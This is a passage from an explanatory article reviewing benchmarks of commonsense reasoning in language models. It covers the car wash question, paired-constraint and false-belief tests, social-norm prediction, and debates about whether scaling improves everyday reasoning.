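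Li's team scores such pairs with two probabilities. The first, pA, is how often the model picks the constrained action (driving, in this case) when the constraint applies. The second, pR, is how often it picks the same action after the constraint has gone. Selectivity is the difference between them, and balanced accuracy puts that difference on the familiar scale where guessing earns 0.5:

S = pA − pR

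Balanced accuracy = (1 + S) / 2

Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00 in the team's paired test, so it never missed a constraint. Its pR was 0.18, meaning it chose the constrained action in 18% of the cases where nothing required it. Its selectivity was therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy was (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. It would have scored 1.00 on an ordinary test. A model that always says "drive" has a pA and a pR of 1.00, a selectivity of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

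HOB was not suitable for this calculation. It contains versions of its scenarios with the constraint removed, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them, with an average of 73.9%. But the two versions of a scenario often differed in several ways at once. Of 100 pairs the team checked, only four were close enough to count as minimal pairs.

### CORE-100

The team therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which a very small edit removes the constraint. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one that a person can take along on foot. Claude drafted the texts, and people decided which ones to keep. Five raters from a pool of 22 judged each version. A scenario passed only if at least four of them agreed on the action and two other people confirmed that nothing else had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. The team finalized each batch before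 testing any model on it.

In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two labelled options. The table's last column covers only the 16 presence scenarios, with the constraint in force.

| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity S | Balanced accuracy | pA, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.85 |
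| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.28 |
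| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | – |

All ten models applied a constraint that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Ordinary accuracy therefore overstated every model's performance by 4 to 11 percentage points and changed their ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on pA and fourth on selectivity.

Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. But the raters' score of 0.867 is probably too high, because their own answers determined which scenarios stayed in the test. The 95% confidence intervals of DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include 0.867. CORE-100 therefore gives no firm evidence of a gap in either direction between people and the best four models, though the gap is large for GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout.

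Models again did worst on presence constraints, with an average pA of 0.73 across all ten models, compared with at least 0.92 for every other family. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving 46% of the time on average. Models applied absent constraints at similar rates in all five families, between 19% and 28%. The presence results come from only 16 scenarios and an analysis not planned in advance, but they match HOB's results, which are based on more questions. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got every presence answer right.

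Automatic graders can make the same mistake as the models. Li's team asked GPT-5.4 to grade answers and told it which constraint each scenario was about. In the versions where the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no errors when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### Whether the famous question still works

Once a question goes viral, copies of it may end up in training data, which is called contamination. Danilevsky told IBM that the car wash question no longer works because it is on Reddit and models have learned it. If she is right, the question has been patched in the same way as Choi's laundry question, and a correct answer is now weak evidence of common sense. A paired test offers some protection, because a model that has only memorised "drive" will still answer "drive" when the errand changes to a gift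 card.

The published reruns do not support her claim for every model. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks ran a version of the question through several companies' ordinary chat apps on 3 May 2026. Of 51 runs, 21 failed outright. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with thinking switched off, but all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 passed when the app set the thinking time automatically. Mistral's results worsened the most: its new default model gave no correct answer in any of three modes, while its predecessor was correct in two.

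Horrocks tried each setting once, so any single result could be luck. In Wunderlich's repeated runs, six of the 11 models that had passed his first test did not pass consistently. There appear to be no published reruns of the car wash question, HOB or CORE-100 on models released since September 2026. The newest results are from July, so the current leading models may do better.

### Do models lack the knowledge or fail to use it?

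A model that recommends walking to the car wash may not have learned that the car has to be there, or it may have learned this and failed to apply it. The difference matters for Choi's argument because more training text could supply missing knowledge but might not make a model apply the knowledge it already has.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, designed a test called SaliTrap to separate the two. It has 1,145 questions, originally in Chinese, each asking for a plan or a calculation that depends on something impossible. In one, a worker must move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel. The user gives the distance, walking speed, load limit and price per trip, and asks how many trips the job will take. The right answer is that the sand would run out through the bottom. In other questions, someone navigates by compass in a strong magnetic field, plans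 to study two days from now to raise their score on an exam that is already over, or pays a supermarket with amusement park tokens.

Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of the questions. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%.

These rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They kept a question only if it had made a strong model fail. If the model answered correctly, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better, and the process repeated. The strong models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all four were then tested on the finished set. Even a model that rarely makes such mistakes would do badly on a test made up of questions that had caused them. The scoring was also strict, because a response that began with the calculations and pointed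 out the impossibility later counted as a failure.

Wu's team also reports that models did worse on questions with more numbers, and takes this as evidence that the numbers distract them. But those questions may differ from the rest in other ways too. HOB's comparison of three cue strengths is better evidence for the same idea, because the scenario stayed the same.

SaliTrap is more useful for showing what models do after they identify a problem. GLM-5.1 identified the trap from the start and declined to continue in 27.1% of questions. In another 44.0%, it identified the trap but produced the plan or calculation anyway. It therefore went ahead in 62% of the cases where it identified the trap early, compared with 20% for Claude Opus 4.7. When a model writes that a funnel cannot hold sand and then calculates the number of trips, its error isn't due to a lack of knowledge about funnels.

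To test this further, Wu and colleagues took the cases in which four models had recognised a trap but complied, and tried two new versions of the prompt. In one, they added a warning that the question contained an impossible premise. In the other, they gave the model only the statement, without the story and the numbers, and asked whether it was feasible. All four models then gave the right answer in at least 90% of the cases. The researchers conclude that models fail to retrieve knowledge that they have.

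The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The team retested cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so the second round mostly confirmed what the first had shown. The team did not retest the cases in which a model never noticed anything wrong, where the knowledge might be missing. The new prompts also made the right answer easy to guess, and they included no feasible statements, so the experiment could not detect a model inclined to call everything impossible.

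Repeated runs of the car wash question provide stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended driving in four of Wunderlich's ten runs and explained that the car needed to be at the car wash. In the other six, it recommended walking because the distance was short. Its weights were the same in every run, so it had the relevant knowledge in all ten but used it in only four.

Further evidence comes from prompts that draw attention to the requirement. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to recommend driving in all 20 trials, Jo asked it, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model corrected itself 95% of the time, though the question strongly hints at the answer. In CORE-100, Li and colleagues added a clause that stated the prerequisite, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. This raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with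 adding an irrelevant clause of the same length. Models that already rarely missed a constraint gained little.

The evidence suggests that when models miss simple physical requirements, they have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. That fits the cautious version of Choi's argument, but it doesn't yet show that scale is the cause, because none of these experiments varied model size while keeping the training method fixed.

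### Whether a better prompt fixes the problem

If models have the knowledge, a suitable instruction might be enough to make them use it. Some of the studies found large gains from such instructions, but one found almost none.

Jo's first study tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials each. Without any instructions, the model never chose driving. It chose driving in 17 trials when the prompt made it work through the situation, task, action and result, a scheme from job-interview training called STAR. In all 17, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the other three it framed the task around the person. Telling the model what kind of car the user had and that it was parked in the driveway helped much less, with the model choosing driving in six trials.

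Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested the same scheme on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the scheme in a ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the scheme was part of a 60-line prompt from a real interview-coaching product, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Jo attributes the errors to the long prompt encouraging the model to state its answer first. Once the model has written "walk", the reasoning that follows comes too late to change the answer. In a separate trial, a reply opened with "Short answer: Walk" and then explained that the car had to be there.

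Both studies are small and use a single question. The second also has no trials of Sonnet 4.6 without the scheme, so it is unclear how much the scheme contributed to the perfect score.

Wu and colleagues tested short instructions on two models, using all 1,145 SaliTrap questions. The best instruction was to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements. With it, GLM-5.1 avoided 57.4% of the traps, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 42.5%, up from 13.4%.

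Li's team ran the paired version of this experiment. They gave each of four models three different instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into steps and resources. The team preregistered the 12 resulting comparisons, fixing the analysis before collecting the data. Only one comparison showed a reliable improvement in selectivity, with the instruction to break down the goal raising DeepSeek R1 from about 0.84 to 0.88. Six of the 12 estimated changes were negative.

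A prompt can raise accuracy on trick questions by making a model over-cautious. Suppose a hypothetical model chooses the constrained action 80% of the time when the constraint applies and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Telling it to watch for hidden requirements raises those rates to 95% and 35%. A test of only trick questions would record a 15-point gain, but selectivity, the difference between the two rates, would still be 0.60. The model would assume constraints more often without getting better at telling when they apply.

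The most extreme real case came from a fourth instruction, which the team analysed separately, to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy hardly changed on questions where a constraint applied, but the model chose the constrained action 31 points more often when no constraint applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

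Overall scores can also mislead in the other direction. On HOB, an instruction to list the necessary conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten runs from 51.2% to 57.8%. The whole gain came from prompts without an active constraint. On prompts with one, which the instruction was meant to help with, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

The favourable studies cannot rule out over-caution. Every errand Jo asked about needed the car, and every SaliTrap question had an impossible premise, so neither study tested whether a model had begun to infer constraints where there were none. Their results show that a prompt can change the answer when a constraint applies, but not whether the model has become better at recognising one.

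CORE-100 does not prove that prompting is useless either. Three of its four models already chose correctly in more than 90% of the cases where a constraint applied, and the fourth in 87%, so they had little room to improve on those cases. Jo's model started from zero. The format may also have made the instructions less effective, because CORE-100 required the answer on the first line. A model that doesn't reason before its visible reply would have had to choose before listing any conditions, the order that Jo found so damaging. The instructions clearly succeeded only with DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason before it answers. Li's team did not test this explanation.

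The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to give models Wu's instruction along with matched tasks that are possible, such as moving the same 300 kilograms of sand in a bucket. A model that had learned to check the premise would reject the funnel and calculate how many trips the bucket would take, whereas an over-cautious model would object to both.

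## Inferring what people believe, want and consider acceptable

The car wash question depends on where an object has to be, but many everyday questions depend on people and require different inferences. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want. Pragmatic inference means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Judging what is acceptable in a situation requires knowledge of social norms.

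### A mislabelled bag of popcorn

Suppose a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. A reader of the story knows that it holds popcorn, but the woman has only the label to go on, so she believes it holds chocolate. Psychologists have used such false-belief stories since the 1980s because a child who is asked what the character believes can't answer correctly by simply reporting what is in the bag.

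Now suppose the bag is made of transparent plastic. The woman can see the popcorn, so she believes the bag holds popcorn, despite the label. This small change to the story reverses the answer. A system that has learned only that stories with misleading labels end in mistaken beliefs will answer "chocolate" both times.

The popcorn stories were central to a dispute that began in 2023. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant, who did not know the hypothesis, write 40 new false-belief tasks that no model could have memorised. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to such stories, such as the transparent bag, and showed many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original story and failed the altered one. The two findings are compatible, because a model can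 match a child on ordinary stories and still depend on those stories taking their usual form.

Later tests supported Ullman's worry about the models of that time. ExploreToM, from 2024, used a search program to find stories about characters' beliefs that models get wrong, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell as low as 9% in some versions. As with SaliTrap, that figure comes from questions chosen for their difficulty. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) also cites Strachan and colleagues (2024) among studies in which models struggled with harder social tasks, such as predicting and judging behaviour.

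### Altered stories on newer models

Ullman's stories are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new stories with the same kinds of alteration. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude on these stories, running Claude with thinking on and off. In one story, Jake finds a see-through shoebox with a "nike shoes" label and toys inside. GPT-5, R1, and Claude with thinking on all got full marks.

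Almost every model scored zero on two of the stories. In the first, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin then moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. The models were asked where Adu will look for the flower when he comes back into the room. The expected answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view there. Every model scored zero. In its reasoning, Claude identified the story as a classic false-belief task, and it gave the standard answer, the chest. In the second story, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium. Only GPT-5 earned any credit, and that was partial.

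De Haan's team suggests that these changes are trivial only to someone who pictures the room. That may be right, but the wording is also partly to blame. The story states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and "will look" could refer to the moment before he sees the flower. The team did not report how people answered the new stories, so we don't know how many would say "suitcase".

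Larger tests show the same pattern more clearly. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a 2025 study of ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories about moved objects. Some of its questions are about a character with a false belief, and others are about a character with a true belief.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
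| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

On questions about false beliefs, o1-preview scored 100%, compared with GPT-4o's 38.5%. Its average score was only 8.5 points higher, however, because it often treated people as mistaken when they were not. A test of false beliefs alone would have missed this error, which is similar to recommending driving to the car wash when someone only wants to buy a gift card.

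These models were even worse at working out what people want. In a test about a character in a home, o1 at high effort answered 95.1% of questions about beliefs correctly but only 59.2% of those about goals. R1 scored 73.5% on beliefs and 24.5% on goals.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) looks for the source of a model's answers in its attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text. The model studied is mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One group of heads tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. The representation can be a belief or something else, such as a photograph that shows an object where it used to be.

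So a model can solve classic false-belief stories largely with a general method for spotting outdated information, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has machinery specific to beliefs. Using a general method isn't a defect in itself, but a person who walks back into the room sees what has changed, while a photograph stays out of date. A model that treated the person's belief like the photograph would make the mistake about the flower, although this link is only a conjecture.

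### Knowing what Mary believes and predicting what she will do

People rarely ask a chatbot outright what somebody believes. More often, a useful answer depends on a belief that nobody mentions. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, including Choi, 2024) tests both situations with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. Each story comes with three questions, which in this case are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

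Mary can't see through the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will pay, and paying is reasonable. Three people checked every story, and the team kept only those all three judged valid. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
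| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% mean that a model is consistently wrong, not unsure. GPT-4o usually judged Mary as if she had known about the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even when told to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. In its written reasoning, it discussed the snake's danger at length without establishing that the neighbour knew about the snake.

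The scores in the first column are weak evidence of understanding, because the main character in SimpleToM is always unaware, so a model that answers "no" every time gets a perfect score on awareness. Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model, scored 91.8%, while the version with three times as many parameters scored 62.1%. This looks more like a tendency to answer "no" than an understanding of what the character knows. Matched stories in which Mary has opened the can would distinguish the two.

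Reminders provide better evidence that models have the knowledge. Gu and colleagues put a model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt before asking about behaviour and judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. Asking models to think step by step helped less. As with hidden physical constraints, a model may have the relevant fact but not use it until the prompt brings it up.

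In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested how much of the gap such help can close in three small open models, using SimpleToM and other benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour, and a reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Gu's team had measured 88.1% on awareness and 38.5% on behaviour for the same model, so the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers run the test.

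When Saxena and colleagues put solved examples from the same kind of story into the prompt, Llama's accuracy on behaviour questions rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy on judgement questions fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. They conclude that ordinary testing understates what models can do, but leave open whether models also lack some of the reasoning.

### Producing a belief in somebody else

A model can predict behaviour just by answering questions, but an agent, a model that acts through tools or software, has to take other people's beliefs into account when it chooses what to do. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the false-belief story. The model had to arrange events so that a character ended up with a particular belief, rather than read that Sally left before Anne moved the marble. It could move objects and send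 characters in and out of rooms, but it couldn't tell them anything.

For example, to make Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby, a model has to let her see it in the kitchen, then send her away so that she doesn't see it being moved. Some tasks combined several such goals, and some required one character to have a belief about another's belief.

The team gave 600 tasks to six models and split the same tasks among 40 people. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the people. For each of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already been achieved and asked the models questions about it. A model passed only if it answered all of them correctly.

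| Model | Passed the questions | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The models' question scores were nearly the same, so the scores could not have predicted how differently the models acted. GPT-5 also completed 74 tasks whose questions it failed, so a failed question did not reliably predict a failed action either. Slater and colleagues could not explain why GPT-5 differed from the rest.

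People's success rates varied less than GPT-5's when the setting changed, for example from a hotel to a military base. The standard deviation across the five settings was about one percentage point for people and nearly five for GPT-5. The comparison is limited because the researchers excluded people who failed two easy practice tasks, and because the characters in the simulation always did as they were told. Even so, GPT-5's result counts against any general claim that language models can describe beliefs but can't act on them.

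### What a speaker means

To understand a remark, a listener often has to work out why anyone would make it. In one story that de Haan and colleagues used, a boy cleaning the kitchen opens a cabinet, and a bag of flour falls out and bursts. His father comes in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" The father can presumably see the flour, and someone who sees it would not sincerely call the kitchen clean, so his apparent praise is sarcastic.

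Claude with thinking on and Grok-3-mini both raised sarcasm as a possibility but answered that the father had noticed only the clean part of the room. They were wrong about what he could see, so the error was as much about belief as about language. Such errors were rare. All the models got full marks on stories about lies, jokes, white lies, pretending and misunderstandings, and GPT-5 also made no mistakes on the sarcasm and double-bluff stories.

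Some apparent failures are due to flaws in the test. Dentella and colleagues (2024) reported that language models lag behind people in understanding simple English statements. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) re-examined that claim in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. In one test item, Cleo kissed Alice, Mary kissed both of them, and the question was, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The answer key had "no", because no sentence states that anyone kissed Mary.

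But people who kiss in greeting usually kiss each other, and "in this context" gives the reader reason to use that knowledge. A model that answered "yes" and explained that Mary was taking part in the kissing received no credit. In 40% of the items, the question was about an action that people typically return, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. People and some of the weaker models made more errors on those items. When Goldberg's team regraded the models' longer answers, they found the original scoring ungenerous or wrong for 25% of them.

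The team also gave the items to 120 people. Those who could look back at the statement while answering scored 85.2%, and those who could not scored 73.0%. GPT-4 scored 81% and OpenAI's o1 100%. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), the version published in the journal Open Mind, concludes that the earlier work overestimated people and underestimated models.

The criticism of the answer key is convincing, but the comparison with people is less so. A language model can use every word of the statement while it produces an answer, so it is arguably fairer to compare it with the people who could reread the statement, and they did slightly better than GPT-4. And o1's perfect score doesn't prove that it understands speakers best. Readers score better under the key if they ignore what usually happens when people kiss, which helps in a logic puzzle but not in conversation.

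### What a situation permits

Whether an act is socially acceptable can depend on the setting. Mumbling is usually a little rude, but in a cinema it may be the most considerate way to speak to a friend. To judge this case correctly, a model must have learned the general rule, and it must identify the setting and infer whether the reason for the rule still applies.

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 acts with 15 settings to make 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview. They used ratings from 555 people in the United States, each of whom judged 50 cases on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked models to estimate the average rating, then checked whether the model or each individual came closer to it. With estimates rounded to whole numbers,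 GPT-4.5 was more accurate than 99.6% of the people, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 98.7%, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

The models predicted an average while the people gave their own opinions, so the tasks were different. Suppose three people rate an act 2, 5 and 8. The average is 5, so two of them are three points off, though neither has misunderstood anything. A model that guesses 4 is closer to the average than either of them. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but a fair comparison would ask people to predict the average too.

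The models' good average accuracy can hide large errors on particular cases. People rated reading in class 7.9 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 predicted about 2.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.0. GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7 for reading in church, where the human average was 6.4, perhaps because it didn't account for people reading hymns and prayers there. All four models underestimated the rating for mumbling at the movies. They also tended to err in the same direction on the same cases, so comparing one model's answer with another's would be a weak check.

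These results cover only American norms. Song and colleagues' survey cites studies in which models adapted poorly to cultural differences and gave different moral judgements when researchers reworded a question or asked it in another language. Most of that work predates the models in Strimling's study, so it doesn't show how well newer models know the norms of other countries. A later section covers whether systems follow the norms they can predict.

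### When people disagree about what is obvious

In 2024 Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts proposed measuring common sense by how far people agree instead of relying on an answer key. Each respondent says whether they agree with a statement and whether they think most other people would. Nguyen and colleagues applied this approach to 35 language models.

A respondent's consensus score, C, is the share of statements on which their own view matches the majority's. Their awareness score, A, is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's view. The overall score is the geometric mean:

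Commonsensicality = √(C × A)

Someone who agrees with the majority on 81% of statements and correctly predicts the majority view on 64% scores √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. People with unusual opinions can still know what others think, and that knowledge raises their score.

The same method can score a statement. Of 22 people who saw "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed. Consensus is now the distance from an even split, scaled from 0 for a tie to 1 for a unanimous vote. Here it is 2 × 19/22 − 1, or 73%. Since 95% correctly expected most people to agree, the statement scores √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83%.

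Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. People's own votes determined the majority answer, which could favour people over the models, but the ranking held up when the researchers corrected for this. Almost all the models did better on facts and statements about the physical world than on figures of speech and social matters.

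Nguyen's team also used each model's probabilities to simulate a population, treating a 90% chance of "yes" as 90% of people agreeing. Two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of only 0.60 in how commonsensical they found each statement. The correlation between the simulated and real populations was at most 0.43 for any model, and 0.13 for GPT-4o. One reason the models' correlations were low is that many models gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, even where people were divided.

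"Human level" can therefore mean several things. GPT-4.5 was better than nearly everyone at predicting an average rating, but most of the models in Nguyen's study agreed with the majority less than a typical person does, and none reproduced the spread of opinion well. The studies used different models and statements, so they don't contradict each other. A system that advises strangers needs to predict the average and also recognise when people are likely to disagree, and a single human baseline does not measure the second ability.

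### Which failures persist

The models that fail ordinary false-belief stories are mostly older ones. GPT-3.5 answered only 36.5% of SimpleToM's awareness questions correctly, whereas GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 all got full marks on the classic stories that de Haan's team used. The stronger models also no longer fail when the story involves a see-through box with a misleading label.

The failure to use a belief lasted longer and was still large in GPT-5 on SimpleToM, even though GPT-5 did well when it had to bring about beliefs through its actions. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so neither result settles how current models behave. The errors about reading in class and in church also come from 2025 models.

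The most recent evidence concerns beliefs about other people's beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports tests from September 2026 with 1,800 questions. When told to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4% correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 45.6%. With HOPTRACE, a more structured method, all four scored between 70% and 73%. These runs did not use the models' extended thinking modes, so they may understate what the models can do. But HOPTRACE raised scores without changing the models' weights, so even in late 2026 some of their errors about other minds were failures to use an ability they already had.

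## What size, further training and longer thinking each contribute

When people say that scaling has improved a model's common sense, they may mean pretraining a larger network (usually on more text), doing more post-training, or letting the model think for longer before it answers. Only the first two change the model's weights.

Choi's objection to brute-force scale is about size. But new models usually combine greater size with further training and longer thinking, and companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to separate the effects. In *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o on 100 brainteasers, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gain came from a larger network. Comparisons that change only one thing are more informative, but there are few of them.

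### Sutton's case for scale

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error, using rewards). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computing power work best in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and simpler methods overtook these programs as computers got cheaper. For example, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search of possible moves, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

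Common sense fits Sutton's pattern so far, since networks trained on text can answer far more everyday questions than decades of hand-written logic could. But his clearest examples, chess and Go, have rules that decide who won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results without human help. Made-up stories about everyday life have no comparable rules for checking whether they are right.

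In his essay, Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. He doesn't argue for larger networks as such. Longer thinking is loosely a kind of search, and post-training by trial and error is a kind of learning, so both count as scale in Sutton's sense, though not as the brute-force scale that Choi criticised.

### Three tests that models caught up with

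In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of sentence pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The two sentences differ only in that word, so a program that relies on which words usually occur together should do little better than chance. At a contest in 2016 the best program got 58%. By 2019 several language models with extra training on such problems got more than 90%, close to human scores. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by a group that included Davis and Marcus, reviews the episode.

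Choi helped write two harder successors, published in 2019. WinoGrande has about 44,000 problems of the same type, after an algorithm removed those that a model could solve from word associations. People scored 94.0% and the best model scored 79.1%. HellaSwag gives four possible continuations for each everyday scene. A language model generated the wrong continuations, and the researchers kept those that fooled other models. People scored 95.6%, and BERT, the best model at the time, scored 47.3%.

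The HellaSwag team also estimated how much pretraining would close the gap, by fitting a line to the scores of models with different amounts of pretraining and extending it to the human score. They calculated that a model would need a billion hours on a single graphics processor, or about 114,000 years, if methods and hardware did not improve, but methods improved almost at once. In 2021 a model called UNICORN, also partly Choi's work, reached 93.9% with 11 billion parameters, after post-training on several commonsense datasets together. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 with only ten examples in its prompt.

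Xiang Lorraine Li and colleagues at DeepMind tested the effect of size more cleanly in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021). They compared models of up to 280 billion parameters that shared one training method, did not train them on the tests, and controlled for answers that a model could guess from superficial cues. They concluded that making models larger would not be enough to reach human-level scores.

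That was a fair reading of their results, but it covered only one way to use computing power. A few months later, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, the largest of those models, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 74.9% on WinoGrande, compared with Gopher's 70.1%, and 80.8% on HellaSwag, compared with 79.2%. Model size and the amount of text are both part of pretraining, so even the first meaning of scale includes two quantities that developers can trade against each other.

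GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag a month before Choi's talk, yet it failed her laundry question. She could therefore accept all these test results and still make her argument. No one appears to have published a rerun of her three questions on the models of late 2026, and a rerun would be hard to interpret because the models may have seen the questions in training.

### SimpleBench

Scores on SimpleBench, a newer test with harder questions, have followed the same pattern. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes more than 200 questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a model answers 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, five times, and its score is the average. Guessing would earn about 17%. GPT-4o got 17.8% and GPT-4o mini only 10.7%, which suggests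 that the tempting wrong options misled the smaller model.

| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| – | Nine people | 83.7% |

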